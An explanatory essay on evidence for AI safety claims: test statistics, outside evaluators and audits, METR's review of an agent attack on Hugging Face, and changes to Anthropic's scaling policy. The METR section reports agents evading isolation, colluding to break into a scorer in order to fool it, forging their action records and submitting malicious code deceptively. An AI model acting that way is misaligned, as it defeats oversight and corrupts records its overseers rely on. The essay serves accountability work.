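Evidence that safeguards work in use has to include records of where they were running, what they caught and what got past them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, normally has classifiers that look for cyberattacks, but OpenAI had switched them off for the evaluation in which the attack began. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they didn't investigate this. Even a perfectly accurate test of the classifiers wouldn't have protected anyone while they were off.

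No test can show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to risk and for what benefit. A company can state its limit in advance, publish its estimate of the risk and explain how it made that estimate. Outsiders can then check whether the estimate is under the limit and argue about whether the limit is too high.

Proving that a company ran or skipped a test doesn't prove whether its model is safe, but campaigners and companies both argue as if it does.

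### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and the model refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

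Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials quickly gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may be far below 1 per cent, but the test can't rule out a rate close to it. In a million uses, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 10,000 failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about 1,000 times in a million, yet it would have a 74 per cent chance of completing the 300 trials without a failure. The tester would need about three million clean trials to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

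The trials also have to be independent. If the tester asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model responds the same way to every repeat of a question, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

The limit holds only for uses like those in the trials. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a determined attacker, and the safeguards fail against half of them. That would produce 500 failures in a million uses, but 300 trials that imitate a random mix of users would produce no failures about 86 per cent of the time. If all 300 trials imitated attackers, the tester would expect about 150 failures. A campaign that asks for "300 tests" should therefore specify whose behaviour the tests must imitate.

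According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Attackers can keep trying, and a model that refuses a request at first could agree after they have rephrased it six times. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

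### From company statements to audits

A company's statement about itself is the weakest evidence. The company decides what to reveal and can leave out tests that went badly. But a statement is still worth having, because it puts the company on record.

A dated document, such as a system card or a safety framework, is a little stronger. The company still writes it, but outsiders can save a copy and compare it with later versions. A card published on the day of release shows that the company had reported test results by then, but not that the tests were good or that the company reported all of them.

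Public testing is the first source for which the company doesn't decide what gets reported. Anyone with an account can ask ChatGPT dangerous questions about medication, as Civic Shout wants medical experts to do, and publish the answers. The company still controls the accounts. It can also change the model at any time, so testers should record the date and version. They can't test a model before its release or one that the company uses only internally.

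Pre-deployment access fills part of that gap. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about important capabilities and safeguards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given evaluators early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. This is a good answer because it names the testers and the versions, so a reader could ask any of the five organisations to confirm it.

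The developer usually decides who gets early access, for how long and to which version, and a contract may limit what evaluators can publish. An evaluator who gets a model two days before release can easily miss something that would take a month to find. Governments may have more say over access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Access dates can also be hard to establish afterwards, as the dispute over UK testing of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

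Even a long test of the final model can't catch everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was a research model that OpenAI told METR it never intended to release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

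Audits go further by giving an auditor access to the company's own records. The auditor of a safety framework could read the test logs, look up who approved a release, and check whether the approval came before or after the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to companies' safety and security practices, and outsiders can see almost nothing of either. But an auditor can't check records the company didn't keep, and can't easily judge whether it met a standard as vague as "appropriate safeguards". The research on factory audits also suggests that access to records isn't enough if the company controls the auditor's income.

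Evaluators placed inside the company, known as embedded evaluators, can follow a model through training, talk to the people building it, and ask for records they didn't know existed when they arrived. So they have a better chance than other outsiders of finding a problem that isn't on anyone's checklist. But they also depend more on the cooperation of the company, which controls the building, the computers and often who they may talk to.

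### METR's six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to the most detailed outside review of an AI incident so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR took no payment, but its analysis used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators noted gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. If the review had ended after two days,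 it would have relied on transcripts that OpenAI had chosen.

Their main findings were about how the agents worked together. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unknowingly given them impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way.

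The investigators also changed the explanation of the motive. In The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first account, the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Locking up the answers more securely would therefore not have removed their motive.

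At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small ways. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The investigators found these cases because they were obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out better forgeries.

OpenAI had considerable influence on the review. It agreed seven questions with the investigators, one of which it had added, and set the dates the review would cover. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach had spread, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. So the review is strong evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI has made a repeat unlikely. The investigators didn't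 see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims.

OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. The investigators could still tell readers about these restrictions, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they described.

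The investigators also couldn't read all the evidence themselves. They had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of words, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself involved in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the analysts lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

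The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers in. They admitted that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. Their honesty is reassuring, but a reviewer with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about future invitations.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. AP reported that other large technology companies had also signed it.

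The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it promised under the accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. Under Anthropic's description, a company could keep its promise by working only with evaluators and never having an audit. Unlike an auditor, an evaluator might test one model and give the results only to the company.

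Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says the six-person team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the models' design because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

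Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. It is creating three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on that level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A campaigner who hears that a company "works with independent evaluators" should ask which level each one is on.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a lot from one another, and from METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detail.

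| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can, with three exceptions | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from earlier runs |
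| Who decides on further access | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the company can remove | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Confidential information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What evaluators can tell readers about removals | That they consider them excessive | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |

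The restriction on Transluce could matter a great deal, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model that only OpenAI used. If Transluce found that another internal model was hiding its mistakes, it couldn't publish the result. It would give its full findings only to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over OpenAI.

Apollo is examining four specific claims, including that models haven't tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. Testing a specific claim like this is a good approach because one clear counterexample would disprove it, but proving it true is much harder. If OpenAI's staff had used a model in a million sessions, and Apollo checked 3,000 at random and found nothing, as many as 1,000 sessions could still contain an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*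 reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, so Apollo may not be able to choose its sample freely.

METR will study alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities within the agreed access. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is probably better counted as help with safety than as a check on OpenAI.

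### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

The November arrangements don't give assessors employee-like access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

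OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That's a fair description of a pilot, and Transluce has agreed with OpenAI that it intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise. But it presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention the stronger promise Altman made on 12 September. He thinks OpenAI may well be keeping its commitments under the accord while quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

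"Employee-like" access is also a poor standard, because employees' access varies widely, from a cook's to a chief scientist's. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessors is better because METR can ask what those assessors can see and report any difference from its own access. A campaign could ask OpenAI to name a specific job for comparison and publish a list of exceptions.

Both companies chose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It has good reasons to screen people who will see its secrets. Anthropic compares its approach to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner and can't remove one for asking difficult questions.

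Publication was the hardest point to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, also call for time to fix problems before findings come out. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but without a deadline a company could delay an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished. The evaluator should be able to publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker.

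Transluce has promised to report which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. That may be the most useful term in any of the agreements, because it lets outsiders count how often the company refused, even though they can't judge whether an evaluator saw enough.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Every source of evidence described so far can miss something an employee knows. A company could leave a failed test out of its system card and the folder it gives an auditor, but the person who ran the test would remember it. Employees can also tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Much of the evidence on OpenAI's compute pledge came from insiders.

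Under Apollo's agreement, an OpenAI employee would find it hard to raise a concern with Apollo quietly. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee would know this and might keep quiet. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing office gossip as a finding, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help more.

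Three OpenAI employees who worked on safety lost their jobs before the November announcement and afterwards said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the announcement he called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". A former employee may be angry with the company, so there is reason for some caution about his opinion of its motives. But few people were better placed to know what access evaluators need. Outsiders can also compare his complaint with the published terms.

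Outsiders can use incident reports to check a claim that safeguards work in use, because an incident shows that the safeguards failed at least once. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log cases of serious misbehaviour by AI agents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that claim.

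A raw count of incidents can mislead. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a rule that punished every logged incident would reward companies for not searching. A campaign could instead ask how many agent sessions the company checked, how many incidents it found, and how long it took to notice each one. If one company finds 80 incidents in ten million sessions and another finds none in a thousand, the second hasn't shown that it is safer, because by the same arithmetic as before, its true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

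### Audits required by law

So far, evaluators have mostly entered AI companies by invitation. Two state bills would give outside checks a firmer legal basis. Illinois's SB 315 would provide for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors.

One advantage of a legal duty to have an audit over a pledge is that the company can't end the audit when the findings become inconvenient. But much will depend on the kind of details that differ between METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI. If the company can choose an auditor, limit the interviews and remove whole findings from the public version, it could comply fully while revealing very little.

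A register of auditors would help a hospital or a pension fund check that the auditor named on an audit is real. It could also make it easier to notice that one auditor had approved every company that hired it. But a listing shows only that the auditor met the register's conditions. A buyer would still have to read the audit to learn whether it covered the tests, the safeguards in use or just the paperwork.

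## What happens when a company changes its promise?

An outside evaluator can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but the developer can usually rewrite the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework any AI company had published, and dropped a promise to stop training or releasing models when it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Anthropic made the change publicly, and its old policy allowed for changes, so people disagree about whether the company broke a promise or revised one.

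### The pause commitment and its replacement

Anthropic worded its original promise cautiously. It wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer).

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would use temporary measures of equal strength. If those weren't adequate, it would withdraw the model from users or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until that model's security was good enough.

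Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When Anthropic must hold back | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic doesn't have | Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model, or every competitor building one has strong safety measures |
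| What lets it continue | Adequate safeguards | If ahead, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of its lead; otherwise, safety measures that match its competitors' |
| Effect of reckless competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, under an exception in a footnote | Anthropic may have no duty to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and a rival with poor safeguards are each a few months from a highly capable model. Version 3.0 doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay in this case, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Many campaigners worry most about this kind of race. The promise to delay also has a high threshold, since a "highly capable" model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and acknowledges that it often won't have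 enough information to tell.

Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders could check whether the company had paused, but they would have little way to check how seriously it had considered pausing.

### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its promise. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

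Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had prioritised competitiveness and growth. It doubted that it could put some of the later safeguards in place alone, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

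Anthropic's broader argument is that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

The announcement doesn't mention pausing. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the biggest change in the policy was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

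It is fair to call the promise in the 2023 wording "implied", but Anthropic wrote "we will pause training" in version 2.2. That clause concerned a security level that Anthropic had already introduced by the time it rewrote the policy. For more dangerous future models, the promise rested mainly on the general commitment at the start of the policy, because Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards those models would need.

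### What the critics object to

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was.

They also think governments would probably pay more attention if a leading developer paused work because its model was too dangerous than if it published a report calling the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without adding the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0.

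Williams and Freund still came to see the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought a pause was likely. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. That is a good argument for honesty, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove so much. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

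Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). If he's right, the lag that led Anthropic to abandon its promise is also a reason to want such a promise.

### When is it fair to revise a promise?

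A company that could never revise its framework would have to keep following rules it knew were wrong. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (change log, Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed testing. Better tests twice a year may well be safer than poor tests four times a year. But from outside, doubling a limit after missing it looks the same as making a rule easier to keep.

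Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case. Before February 2026, a model would reach the lower of Anthropic's two research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, based on doubling the pace of AI progress.

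In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if the overall pace stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace and AI tools restored it, the model behind those tools wouldn't cross the threshold under the July wording.

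Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a constant pace may not be a sign of this. It also admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". These reasons are plausible, but each revision made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic's models were getting closer to automating research.

Although the timing looks bad, the rewrite didn't let Anthropic escape an imminent pause, at least on its own assessment of the model. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level threshold, version 2.2 wouldn't have required a pause, because Anthropic already had the required security. Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

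Competitors' behaviour can also justify an exception, but a company should state the exception when it makes the promise. Anthropic stated one in 2023, though only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 competitors' behaviour largely determined whether Anthropic had promised to delay at all.

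A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, since a company will readily delay a model it has no reason to release. If the company can withdraw the promise when pausing becomes expensive, employees and customers can't rely on it. A campaign could accept revisions but ask that the old rules continue to apply to every model already in training. Under that rule, version 3.0 would have covered only models that Anthropic started training after 24 February. If none of its existing models was close to requiring a pause, this would have cost the company little.

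### What can a campaign still claim?

A campaign can accurately say that Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it later withdrew the promise. Both versions of the policy are on the company's website. To show that Anthropic broke version 2.2 of the policy, the campaign would need evidence that a model reached a threshold without the required safeguards between 14 May 2025 and 24 February 2026. Deploying such a model later might be dangerous, but it wouldn't breach a policy that was no longer in force.

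The campaign could also point out that Anthropic changed the promise before it faced the situation it feared, a race in which a careful developer paused and others continued. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". The old exception would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to describe its advocacy if it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on comparisons with competitors to justify continuing. The campaign could ask Anthropic to describe its advocacy now, including the money it has spent and the laws it has supported.

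An employee who turned down another job because of the pause commitment might have a better legal claim than a campaign group. But the employee would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a policy that Anthropic had openly reserved the right to change.

The current policy contains other promises that a campaign can check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, so a seven-month gap would be a clear breach. It has also promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A campaign could ask for the reviewer's name and findings, though the policy doesn't expressly require Anthropic to publish them.

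### Did other companies weaken their pledges?

In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic's own documents confirm the institute's finding about Anthropic, but for the other three companies the finding is still only the institute's claim. Their frameworks contain the escape clauses described earlier, but those clauses show only that the promises are conditional. To show that a company weakened a promise, a campaign needs an earlier version in which the promise was stronger.

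The institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat from pause commitments, but doesn't mention pausing in its main recommendations to OpenAI or Meta. A campaign that repeats the finding should quote the old and new wording for each company it accuses.

By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute objected that the companies would pause only if others in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The companies also did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide, so nobody could show that they had broken their promise.

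### Ways to make a promise last

Companies can make a promise harder to withdraw in several ways, but only some of them give anyone power to enforce it.

| Method | Who can act | What can follow | How the company can still escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public change log | Anyone who reads it | Bad publicity | Record the change and accept the criticism |
| Notice before changes | Staff, customers and campaigners | Resignations or lost business before the change | Wait until the notice period ends |
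| Outside approval | The body that must approve | The old promise stays in force | Persuade or replace its members |
| Contract | The other party | Compensation, a court order or an end to the contract | Renegotiate, or wait for it to expire |
| Company charter | Usually directors or shareholders | A court order against the decision | Win enough votes to amend the charter |
| Law | Usually a public authority | Penalties or a court order | Comply narrowly, or lobby for a weaker law |

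A change log is useful and takes little work. Anthropic's log shows that in July the company stopped promising to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees. For several small updates, Anthropic also published a copy of the policy with every change marked. It listed no marked copy for version 3.0, the biggest change, and the log entry for that version is two sentences with a link to an explanation.

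Notice gives people time to object. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new policy "before any changes take effect", but an hour's notice would have satisfied that promise. In version 3.0, it promised only to publish changes "prior to or on" the day they took effect. The company announced version 3.0 on its effective date, so most outsiders learned about it too late to influence it. A campaign could ask for 60 days' notice, with an exception for changes that make a commitment stricter.

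Under both versions of the policy, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the directors. The policy itself doesn't give the trust a veto. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic could also let the trust block any revision that weakens a commitment. With that power, the trustees might still have approved version 3.0, but outsiders would have known that people with no financial interest in the company had accepted its reasons for the change.

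A contract gives an outside party a right to sue, as the unions had when they took clothing brands to arbitration in Bangladesh. A hospital buying an AI system could make the developer's safety framework part of the contract. The contract should include a dated copy of the framework, because a clause referring to "the current version" would let the developer change its obligations by updating a web page. The hospital could still decide not to enforce the contract, so a campaign might ask to become a party to it or ask for an express right to enforce the safety terms.

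A charter, the legal document that sets out how a company is governed, is usually harder to change because both the board and the shareholders have to approve amendments. That protection may be weak at Anthropic, where the founders control just over half the votes on general matters. A charter would also be a poor place for a precise capability threshold, since Anthropic has revised one of its thresholds three times in five months. It could instead require the company to get the trust's consent before weakening its safety framework.

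### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects whistleblowers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

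Because the company writes the framework, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose a framework contains 50 specific duties and the company has a 2 per cent chance of missing each one in a year. It should expect one violation a year, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If it rewrites 40 of those duties as things it "may consider", it should expect one violation every five years.

The expected saving of up to $800,000 a year is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a violation could also lead to a public lawsuit that exposes embarrassing internal documents, and the company's lawyers may worry about that more than the fine. Legislators could limit the incentive to drop promises by requiring every framework to include certain ones, such as a measurable condition for halting deployment.

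Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under SB 53 and similar laws, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A campaign that caught Anthropic breaking the voluntary policy couldn't assume that the company had broken the law. The campaign would have to find the same promise in the compliance framework or convince the attorney general that the law covered both documents.

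In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The dispute is about the ambiguous phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's framework.

At the release, OpenAI had described safeguards including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026). It presented them as protection against cyberattacks, so they don't settle the complaint, which was about safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

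The two organisations already had a difficult relationship. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had told The Decoder that OpenAI subpoenaed his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. OpenAI said it sent a similar subpoena to another advocacy group to look for possible conflicts of interest connected with OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk. This history is a reason to check the Midas Project's claim against the public framework, but it doesn't make the claim wrong.

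Fortune reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines and become the first test of the law. The law limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a total of several million would require several violations. The attorney general would have to argue that each missing safeguard, or perhaps each day without one, counted separately. If a single release counted as one violation, a company that skipped ten required safeguards would face the same maximum fine as a company that skipped one.

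OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill that would have required safety tests before some releases, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The company says it didn't oppose SB 53, and it has since asked California to strengthen the law. One useful amendment could require a developer to publish its interpretation of any ambiguous promise, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, before testing a model. If the developer didn't, the stricter reading would apply.

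## How can anyone tell whether a campaign worked?

A company that does what a campaign asked may have been planning to do it anyway. PauseAI's 2025 campaign over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good case for testing this, because the group published its demands in advance and Google replied on the record. PauseAI is an international network of activists who want to halt development of the most advanced AI until it can be made safe.

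### Five weeks without detailed safety results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". The company claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety results. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government had tested it too (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In Britain, that would have been the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

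A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and publishes a model card at the full launch. But TIME reported that Google had already rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had only a brief section on safety, and TIME counted eight pages while Fortune counted six. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them. Nolan (2025) writes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a longer report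 followed in late June.

### The protest and the letter

On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside the London office of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The figure of "more than 100 attendees" in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* is a forecast, not a count. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* overstates the case in saying the Gemini release had "no external evaluation", because outsiders knew at the time only that Google hadn't reported one.

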